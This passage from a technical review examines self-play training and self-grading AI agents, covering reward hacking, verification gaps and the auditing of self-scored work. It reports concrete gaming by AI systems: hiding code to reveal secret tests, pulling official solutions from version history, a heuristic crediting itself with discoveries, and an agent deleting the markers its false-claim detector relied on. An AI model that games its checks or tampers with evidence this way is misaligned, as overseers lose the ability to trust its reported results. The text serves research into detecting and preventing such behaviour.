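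This is odd, because the proposer gets no reward for a question outside the band from 0.3 to 0.7. The training method may explain why it didn't recover. As in ZeroGUI, the proposer learns only from differences in reward within a group, which here has four questions. By the last iteration, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions fell inside the band. At that rate, about 77% of groups ($0.936^4$) would contain no rewarded questions, so the proposer would learn nothing from them. Its output had also become much less random, so it seldom tried anything that might have earned more reward.

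Two common measures of variety did not detect the change. Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the questions in a set share, stayed flat throughout. So did the novelty rate, which is the share of questions that are far enough from every earlier question when a language model converts their text to vectors. Both measures depend on the text of the questions, so the same calculation with a new story can count as a new question.

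The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. A thousand copies of one question score 1, and a thousand entirely unrelated questions score 1,000. The score did show the stall. It and a measure of how much learnable structure the questions contained both stopped changing after the second iteration.

A word-level measure of variety can also rise just because questions get longer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered as the questions became dramatically longer and so contained more word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, which Yu and colleagues attributed mainly to their length.

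Dineen and colleagues' remedy, vocabulary dropout, removes a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer can use, except those needed for formatting, and draws a new selection for each batch. A phrase that earned a high reward in one batch may therefore be unavailable in the next. Vocabulary dropout raised variety on every measure the researchers tracked.

After five iterations with a quarter of the tokens removed, the larger solver averaged 43.8% on six maths tests, compared with 39.4% without dropout and 38.9% before training. About 1.8 points of the 4.4-point gain over the result without dropout came from one test, AMC, on which the result without dropout had a standard error of 7.7 points. The smaller solver gained one point when the researchers removed 15% of the tokens and lost nearly two when they removed 25%.

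The added variety came with more bad questions. Dineen and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check the larger proposer's questions from the last iteration.

| | No dropout | A quarter of the tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions inside the band | 510 | 1,408 |
| Well-posed questions | 465 (91%) | 1,112 (79%) |
| Questions with a correct answer supplied | 163 (32%) | 325 (23%) |

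Vocabulary dropout doubled the number of questions with correct answers, but it increased the number of wrong answers even more. In every version, the share of correct answers fell over the five iterations, from 56–81% to 32–39%. Dineen and colleagues conclude that disagreement among a solver's answers can't separate hard questions from badly posed ones, and that dropout doesn't solve this problem.

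To test the value of variety by itself, one experiment used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to remove every question whose answer it couldn't confirm. A new model trained on the remaining questions scored 41.3% when they had been written under dropout and 38.2% when they hadn't. Variety evidently helps when the answers are right, but here a model outside the loop had to decide which ones were.

Because the collapse comes so early, the researchers warn that measures taken after the first iteration may be too late. This should be a problem for R-Diverse's memory, which is empty during the first iteration. But R-Diverse's comparison of reasoning works from the start, and may be enough to keep the proposer from narrowing to a few kinds of question before the memory fills.

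### Questions from outside

Another approach is to bring in material that the models didn't write. Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, adds a small set of questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 examples from the web. Before writing a question, the proposer receives between zero and five examples from this set, chosen at random. When it receives none, it works as in R-Zero. The solver trains on both the invented questions and examples from the set, with extra weight on the examples.

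SPICE, an earlier system that Yu and colleagues include in their comparison, has the proposer base each question on a document from a large collection. The proposer takes a fixed correct answer from the text, so the solver's reward no longer depends on a vote. The proposer still gets the highest reward when the solver's results are evenly split, so an ambiguous question can still be rewarded highly. But the topic will usually change from one document to the next.

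The table shows average scores on nine maths and general reasoning tests. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

| Training | Outside material | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few | About 2,300 examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few | About 11,600 examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
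| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

With 5% of the examples, the larger R-Few model slightly outperformed the model trained on all of them. The smaller R-Few model did less well in this comparison. Neither R-Few nor SPICE leads consistently, and that comparison is less certain because Yu and colleagues took SPICE's scores from its own report instead of running it themselves.

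R-Few's questions stayed varied and kept roughly the same length during training, unlike R-Zero's. But the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better questions, because the solver was also trained directly on the examples and their answers. Some improvement would be likely even if the proposer had not used the examples.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a position paper by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), gives more direct evidence that examples widen the range of tasks. The researchers had several recent models write 1,000 tasks each without any examples. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had a Vendi score of only 12.0, and GPT-5.5's set scored 11.1. The best method using examples from a pool of 175 existing tasks reached 29.1, higher than the pool's own score of 20.0. These models hadn't been trained as proposers, so part of the narrowness exists before they are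 rewarded for proposing tasks. The experiment measured a single round of writing and doesn't show whether the added variety would survive training.

### How long the remedies have lasted

R-Diverse has the best record among the remedies that add no outside questions or answers. Its scores rose in all five iterations for both model sizes, but it relies on two other pretrained models to compare questions. Vocabulary dropout uses no outside models or data. It kept the questions more varied for five iterations, but the supplied answers grew less accurate throughout.

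R-Diverse's solver trained for only 75 steps over five iterations, which is too few to show that its gains would last over long training. R-Zero's smaller model also improved for three iterations, then lost almost all of its gains in the next two. Adding outside material hasn't been shown to work over much longer training either. R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps, and the R-Few paper claims only that the method delays the plateau seen in R-Zero.

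## Whether stronger agents exploit their own scoring more

Nearly all the models that trained on their own votes or questions were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer. A much stronger model might do better or worse, because it would find more behaviour that a judge wrongly passes but would also make fewer of those mistakes when judging. If the same model both acts and judges, the outcome depends on which ability improves faster.

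Whether stronger agents exploit their own scoring more also depends on the goals. In the invented example below, a stronger model replaces a weaker one as both agent and judge. The stronger model's failures are more convincing, so the judge passes twice the share of them. For simplicity, the judge never fails a real success.

| | True success | Failures that pass | False positives among all attempts | False positives among passes |
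|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 10% | 8% | 29% |
| Stronger model, same goals | 60% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Stronger model, harder goals | 20% | 20% | 16% | 44% |

The stronger model fails half as often on the same goals, so its record is more trustworthy. But if it moves on to harder goals and again succeeds only 20% of the time, nearly half of its recorded successes are false. A stronger agent can therefore exploit its scoring less on a fixed set of tasks and still exploit it more when it chooses its own.

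### What a model gains by checking its own answers

A model can learn from answers it has approved only if it approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. A generator answers each question many times, a verifier scores the answers, and a filter keeps those with high scores. The gap is the improvement in average accuracy $J$:

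$$\text{gap}=J_{\text{kept}}-J_{\text{all}}.$$

On a single question, let $t$ be the share of right answers, and let $m$ and $f$ be the verifier's error rates on right and wrong answers, as before. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{t(1-t)(1-m-f)}{t(1-m)+(1-t)f}.$$

The gap is positive whenever $1-m$ is greater than $f$. With LMA3's judge and a generator that is right 50% of the time, it would be 41 percentage points. If the generator is right 99% of the time, the gap can't exceed one point, even with a perfect verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible, $1-t$.

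They used two sets of maths problems to test Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model produced 128 answers per question and checked them itself. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every method of checking, even though these models could solve some of the problems. When models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, but the absolute gap did not.

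The type of task also mattered. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles, with gaps in percentage points.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking a completed sudoku takes much less work than solving one, but only the largest models checked well enough to benefit. On trivia, no model gained more than a point. Song and colleagues argue that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so checking adds little.

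Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify this in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores, although the gap closed for events with enough coverage. The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to sort their own, which may be harder to tell apart.

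When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A self-judging agent could likewise learn a new behaviour while its judge still accepts the old one.

Larger models don't seem to keep improving themselves for more rounds than smaller ones. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on answers the models themselves had approved. The gap in accuracy between approved answers and all answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four. The models also became less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to approve rare but correct answers.

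### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

To separate the two abilities, Song and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes. A larger verifier increased the gap, while a larger generator reduced it because its errors were harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why. It reports that weak models tend to contradict themselves, which exposes their errors. Strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, and verifiers accept more of their wrong answers.

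*Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check the steps in their own and one another's answers to difficult maths problems. All three found errors more easily in the answers of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own answers but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it was worst at catching errors in its own answers. The LMA3 test lacked this comparison between models. The results fit self-preference but don't rule out a shared blind spot.

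Larger judges are not always harder to fool, either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one written to exploit the judge. The models preferred the good response 68% to 84% of the time on average. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack. However, the models came from different families, so differences in their training could explain this result.

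Newer general-purpose models are somewhat better at detecting exploitation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, tested whether models could identify cheating commands in 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. The transcripts typically contained one cheating command among 264. A language model had inserted the cheating into 128 of the transcripts, and it occurred naturally in the other 41. Claude Opus 5 got the best F1 score, 65%, compared with 52% for the older Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53% and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 51%. Opus 5 still missed an average of 27% of the cheating commands per transcript.

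### Early evidence on optimisation and capability

The first experiments on this question used judges that were separate from the agent and stayed fixed. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a large reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. A language model then produced many answers, and the researchers kept the one that a smaller reward model scored highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original distributions of answers, the change in true reward approximately followed

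$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. True reward rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$, then falls, and by $d=\alpha/\beta$ the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models postponed the decline. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't suffer a noticeably worse decline. In that experiment, then, a better judge helped and a better actor did little extra harm.

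Also in 2022, Alexander Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents faulty rewards in several simulated environments and varied how capable the agents were, for example by changing the size of their networks. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly because agents above a certain level of capability switched to a different strategy. Researchers could not have predicted these drops from tests on weaker agents.

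In 2024, Jane Pan and colleagues had one copy of a language model repeatedly edit an essay in response to ratings and comments from another copy, which acted as the judge. The ratings rose, but human readers found that the essays' quality stayed the same or fell. Neither copy received further training, so the editing copy had exploited the judge just by following its feedback. The severity of the exploitation depended on the model's size and on how much of the conversation the two copies shared.

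Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) draw on work of this kind in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, to argue that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. A reward reduces a complicated aim to a simple score, so good and bad behaviour can get the same score, and a stronger model is better at finding the easier way to get it. If the judge is also learning, they expect the actor and judge to end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. They present this as a hypothesis, and tests on recent models give it mixed support.

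### Tests on recent coding agents

Stronger models did better in one of these tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from writing a small parser to building an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a user would. For an agent that relies on the visible tests, the gap between the two pass rates is the difference between apparent and true success.

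Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Larger tasks produced larger gaps. When the reference program was ten times longer, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points. Giving agents more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably shrink the gap. As in the invented example, capability and difficulty had opposite effects on the gap.

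A large gap doesn't prove that an agent was gaming the tests. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers, but others wrote features that worked separately and failed together. An honest but mediocre programmer could make that second mistake, so limited skill may explain part of the weaker models' poor results.

Two other benchmarks also found that exploitation doesn't simply rise with capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with an exploit rate of 0%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but that o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. It also raises the possibility that hacking is moving to harder tasks rather than declining, which a benchmark of fixed difficulty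 would miss.

The largest swings come from an audit by the company Scale AI, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), in which Luo, Luu and colleagues examined passing attempts on several benchmarks. They counted a pass as hacked only if the record showed a deliberate exploit that was relevant to the grade, such as retrieving the official solution from a project's version history. The table gives their results for SWEBench Pro, in which agents repair real software.

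| Model | Tasks passed | Share with confirmed hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Hacking rates rose with capability up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell with the next release from each company, so greater capability did not make the rise permanent. The causes are uncertain because Luo and colleagues did not standardise the agents' access to version histories and the internet. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the rate instead rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1.

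For Fable 5.1, the fall on SWEBench Pro probably reflects a real change in behaviour. The model passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had hacked 12 of those 13. If Fable 5.1 had just hidden its exploits better, it would presumably still have passed them. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret. It passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had hacked 71, so Astra evidently passed most of those 71 too, either honestly or by a method the audit missed.

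### When cheating decides the score

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, met the same problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in a preliminary submission to reveal the secret tests.

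The result depends almost entirely on how the cheating counts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. METR also set and scored the tasks, so the figures are not direct evidence about self-set goals. But if an agent's own judge accepted the cheating as success, the agent would record the highest figure, at least 24 times the lowest, and would have no way of noticing the difference.

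METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR adds that it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR's post predates GPT-6 Astra, but the warning applies to Astra's 0% in the Scale AI audit.

### A model that sets, attempts and grades its own tasks

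People supplied the tasks in all of these tests. Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing self-set goals on a current model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote ten research tasks, attempted them, graded the attempts by its own criteria, and judged whether the tasks were sound. It then revised the tasks, for ten rounds in all. A weaker model also attempted them. The tasks were meant to be sound but hard, so low scores counted in favour of a version of the tasks.

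Without human guidance, Muse Spark scored 100 out of 100 on each of its first three versions and 90 on the best one. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, scored 98 on that version. When people supplied detailed instructions and source material for a benchmark about peer review, the scores fell to 44 and 66. Muse Spark's reviews did catch some faults that high scores alone couldn't explain, including a set of tasks whose files revealed the answers.

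Muse Spark gained nothing from easy tasks, so this wasn't reward hacking. It apparently couldn't think of harder tasks that were also sound. An agent rewarded for high scores would have the same weakness and a reason not to overcome it. Some of the high scores could also come from lenient grading, since Muse Spark graded all the answers. The unguided result comes from a single run, and the experiment didn't train the model on its scores.

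### Agents that change the record of their success

Some exploits depend more on an agent's access than on its skill. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that discovered new concepts and heuristics, which were its rules for making discoveries. Eurisko chose a topic, such as number theory or games, then chose a task within it, such as finding examples of prime palindromes, and reviewed the outcome. Each concept and heuristic had a numerical worth, and the program could edit its own control procedure. Lenat reports that its attempts to edit that procedure always ended in bugs.

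One of Eurisko's heuristics, H59, made a smaller change. By Lenat's account, its worth quickly rose to nearly the maximum of 999, and at first nobody could see why. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Other safeguards were difficult because the rules could modify any code written to restrain them, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it.

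Eurisko generated many rules and kept those with high worth, so a rule like H59, which happened to edit the credits, would survive even though it couldn't reason about its judge.

A more recent case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Its designers wanted the agents to stop claiming to have used tools they had not used, so they scored them with a program that looked for these false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the program relied on, while the false claims continued. A language model had planned this change, so it took more skill than H59's, but it also depended on being able to edit the evidence. A stronger agent will usually find more ways to get that access, and a judge's skill does not help if the record it reads is false.

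### Does the habit spread?

An agent that learns to satisfy a judge without doing the work might also become deceptive in other settings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack in its coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The environments and models are private, so others can't easily check how general the effect is.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained the models on programming problems with scoring that three known hacks could defeat. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the model learned about the hacks beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic documents.

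All four models learned to hack in the first version and two did in the second, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the second version, the worst run misbehaved in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. A single test, of whether the model would frame a colleague, accounted for 10.8 of those 12.8 points. In the first version, wider misbehaviour hardly changed in GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the four models, but size may not be the reason, because the model had already been through OpenAI's own training.

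Hacking can't account for all of the misalignment in these experiments. The synthetic documents alone made two of the models more misaligned before they had hacked anything. A comparison model for the worst run, trained in environments without the hacks, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

Other work also suggests that training a model to reward hack leads to some misbehaviour elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that o3-mini sabotaged oversight more often after training to reward hack on programming tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the wider effect in a simple open environment, with four or five training runs per condition. It also confirmed that models misbehave less elsewhere when the training prompt tells them the hack is acceptable, a remedy called inoculation prompting. Trying to implant a belief through synthetic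 documents did not protect the models, even though behavioural tests suggested that they had adopted the belief.

None of these experiments involved agents that set their own goals, and there appears to be no direct test of whether self-reward hacking spreads. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the spread may depend on whether the model has learned to treat the hack as forbidden. If an agent's judge mistakes a fried potato for a roasted one, the agent breaks no rule it could recognise, so it may learn a false idea of roasting but nothing about deception. An agent that removes evidence of its own false claims is much more like the models in these experiments.

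## Long-running agents that grade their own work, and evaluation from outside

An agent can mistake failure for success without learning to do so. Many language-model agents now work in cycles for hours or weeks, and judge at the end of each cycle whether their latest change was an improvement. The model's parameters stay fixed, but each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, so mistakes accumulate in the work.

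### An agent that improves a signup page

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, call this failure a progress mirage, meaning that the agent's own record shows progress while the real results stand still or get worse. To measure it, they had an agent edit a small website to get as many signups as possible. The agent could change the landing page, signup steps and marketing text. A program simulated the visitors and calculated the number of signups from four features: whether the page had a clear invitation to sign up, the size of the page, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text. The agent didn't know the features or their weights. Within a run, every version of the site met the same simulated visitors, so luck couldn't change the count.

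Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator either accepted it, which put it on the live site, or rejected it, which undid it. Park and Choi kept the agent, its tools and its task the same and varied only the evaluator:

- The self-verdict accepted any edit for which the agent gave a reason.
- The strong judge was a more capable model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
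- The outside evaluator accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Three runs of each arrangement gave 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

| | Self-verdict | Strong judge | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
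| Ineffective or harmful changes accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Real improvements accepted | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Signups at the site's best point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The outside evaluator's 0% is true by definition, so only the other two columns provide evidence. Every accepted change that brought no gain reduced signups.

One run in which the agent judged its own work shows how it can keep recording improvements after results start to get worse. Signups began at 33. The agent removed two steps from the signup process (47 signups), rewrote the landing page with a clear invitation (95) and removed a verification step (104). It then added praise from users, an email field and a named testimonial, and signups fell to 98, 97 and 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements. The first few fixed obvious faults, so what seemed plausible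 also worked, but after that plausibility was no longer a good guide.

The strong judge did better than the self-verdict, but its approval was weak evidence. It passed 63% of the improvements and 40% of the other changes, so a pass multiplied the odds that a change was an improvement by only about 1.6, versus about ten for LMA3's judge. Its reasons were sensible, but the files contained no information about how these visitors would respond. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits because they seemed to make signing up easier, and signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because they seemed to have broken some links, but they would have added 15 and 16 signups.

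Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success could be checked in the files. The site had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now made no mistakes. When the agent judged its own work, it still accepted every change, and half of those changes achieved nothing, although this time they did no damage. So a competent judge fails when it lacks the evidence, but an agent that relies on its own verdict fails even when the evidence is available.

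The outside evaluator also told the agent the signup numbers, which may have helped. When Park and Choi withheld the numbers and returned only the verdict, the site still reached an average of 110 signups. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from blocking bad changes rather than from what the agent learns about the visitors.

These results come from a preliminary draft covering one agent, one strong judge and three runs per arrangement. The judge's 44% is four changes out of nine. If those verdicts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three quarters. Park and Choi also chose the simulator's weights, which determine how often a plausible change backfires. They note that, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas experts found plausible failed to help in real website experiments. They also replaced the definition of a mirage registered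 in their draft plan with a more sensible one. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect. Under it, all three arrangements would have scored 0%, because the accepted failures on this task all did harm.

The experiment grew out of a case that outsiders can't check. An agent ran a consumer website, which Park and Choi don't name, for six weeks and 61 cycles. A cycle counted as a success if it produced a new way of analysing the problem. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It noticed the stagnation, but that observation could also count as a new analysis.

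### How well agents check their work at the command line

An agent that works through a command line often has better evidence than a website's source files, because it can run its program and see what happens. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each task. For each attempt, three language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and classified what the agent's next checks found. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment and ran the benchmark's official tests to learn whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

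The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they caught. Solutions that passed the agents' own checks were right 51.5% of the time.

A pass is weak evidence of correctness because most first solutions were wrong. Of every 100, about 32 were right and 68 wrong. The agents' checks passed about 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones, so nearly half of the solutions that passed were wrong. Checking was still worthwhile, because the work after the first solution raised the average success rate from 31.9% to 57.3%.

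| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions caught | Passes that were right | Caught errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% |

The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors than the weaker ones did, but the work they passed was still more likely to be correct. They were also much better at fixing errors.

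These results qualify the conclusion from the experiment with the five visible requirements. Terminal tasks also come with written instructions, but the agent has to work out which test would expose a mistake. An agent that writes a script to read database addresses might try one address, see it work, and never try the format that breaks the script.

The three labelling models in this study got between 77% and 87% of labels right on 20 attempts that people had checked. All the agents ran in the same software framework, and another framework might change how often they check.

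Luo and colleagues also found that models can learn to check better. They had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model take over to check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's part. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on the benchmark rose from 46.4% to 63.3%, compared with 55.1% after training on the stronger model's complete solutions. The method still depends on outside evaluation, because the researchers kept only the demonstrations that passed the official tests.

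### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

An outside evaluator reads the state of the world directly, and the agent can't write to or retrain the evaluator. Running the evaluator as a separate program isn't enough if the agent can get into it. Park and Choi put the agent and the simulated visitors on separate, unconnected networks. The simulator could read the website's files, but the agent couldn't read the simulator's records. Before each run, they put a secret text on the simulator's network and confirmed that their own control program could fetch it and the agent couldn't. After every cycle, they searched the agent's output and files for the secret and never found it.

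Such precautions protect the measurement, but the metric can still be a poor choice. Signups rose when the agent removed the email confirmation step, so the outside evaluator would accept that change. The strong judge rejected it because it would inflate the count with unverified signups. This verdict counts as a mistake in the experiment, but many website owners would agree with it. If an agent also sees the exact score after every cycle, it could eventually work out which features the evaluator rewards and pursue those instead of user satisfaction.

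Real results are also slower and noisier than simulated ones. Suppose 10% of a website's visitors sign up and a change would raise this to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the evaluator would have to show each version to about 15,000 visitors. On a site with little traffic, a single cycle could take months. An evaluator that skipped the statistics and accepted every measured rise would accept about half of the changes that do nothing. A strict evaluator wrongly rejects maintenance work that has no effect on signups, and changes that make things worse before they make them better.

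### Auditing an agent that scores itself

Designers can audit a sample of attempts when having an outside evaluator check every one would be too slow or expensive. Suppose an agent has recorded 10,000 attempts at its own goals and graded 1,310 of them, or 13.1%, as successes.

The audit begins with people labelling a random sample of attempts. They should work from evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the final state of the files, and give their own verdicts before seeing the judge's. The sample has to include attempts that the judge marked as failures, because otherwise it can't reveal false negatives. The labellers can also mark goals that were too vague to judge or already met at the start.

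Comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts gives its two error rates, the share of failures it passes ($f$) and the share of successes it misses ($m$). Suppose both are 9%, as for LMA3's judge. The next step is to correct the success rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported rate $s$ gives the true rate

$$t=\frac{s-f}{1-m-f}=\frac{s+(1-f)-1}{(1-m)+(1-f)-1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the second form to estimate how common a disease is when their test for it makes mistakes. For the invented agent,

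$$t=\frac{0.131+0.91-1}{0.91+0.91-1}=\frac{0.041}{0.82}=0.05.$$

Only about 500 of the 10,000 attempts met their goals, although the agent recorded 1,310 successes.

The corrected success rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate $f$. It would be 11.5% if $f$ were 3%, but zero if $f$ were 13.1%, in which case every recorded success could be a false positive. The 44 failures in LMA3's test are too few to tell these cases apart. Measuring $f$ to within one percentage point would require about 3,100 labelled failures, and the corrected success rate would still be uncertain by about 1.2 points.

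For a single agent, there is a cheaper way to get the same precision. The labellers examine 200 attempts drawn at random from the passes and another 200 from the failures. Suppose 70 of the passes (35%) and one of the failures (0.5%) turn out to be real successes. Weighting each group by its share of all attempts gives

$$t=0.131\times 0.35+0.869\times 0.005\approx 0.05,$$

again with a margin of roughly 1.2 points. Because the labels come from this agent's own attempts, the estimate doesn't rest on error rates measured on another agent. The correction formula is more useful when the same error rates apply to many agents or many batches of attempts.

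Auditors can also plant goals that nobody can achieve. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends adding such "canary" cases to a test set, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Any pass on a canary is a false positive, so no one has to label it. However, a judge may reject an obviously impossible goal more easily than a near miss, so canaries may understate the judge's usual false-positive rate.

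An accurate success rate doesn't show that the successes were worth anything, since an agent that keeps opening the same fridge succeeds 100% of the time. The audit therefore next tests the agent on hidden goals that it didn't choose and has never practised, and a program or a person checks the outcomes. The surprise test in the potion game similarly showed how little GPT-5 had learned from its many successes. The goals have to stay hidden from the agent and from anyone who uses the scores to choose between versions of it. Wahi describes agents that scored 100% by reading stored answers in their environment, when their true capability was 68%. His system also warns if an update raises the score on training cases but not on held-out ones.

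The last step is to measure variety. Ecologists describe the variety of species in a habitat with Hill numbers, named after Mark Hill, and these work equally well for goals. The auditors sort a sample of truly achieved goals into kinds. If $p_i$ is the share that belongs to kind $i$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$${}^{q}D=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The higher the order $q$, the less the rare kinds count. At $q=0$, the formula gives the number of kinds. At $q=2$, it becomes $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which depends mostly on the common kinds. At $q=1$ the exponent is undefined, but as $q$ approaches 1 the result approaches $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy used for the potion game.

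Each Hill number can be read as a number of equally common kinds. Suppose one agent divides its successes evenly among ten kinds of goal, while another has 91% of its successes in one kind and 1% in each of nine others.

| | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal kinds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One kind at 91%, nine at 1% | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |

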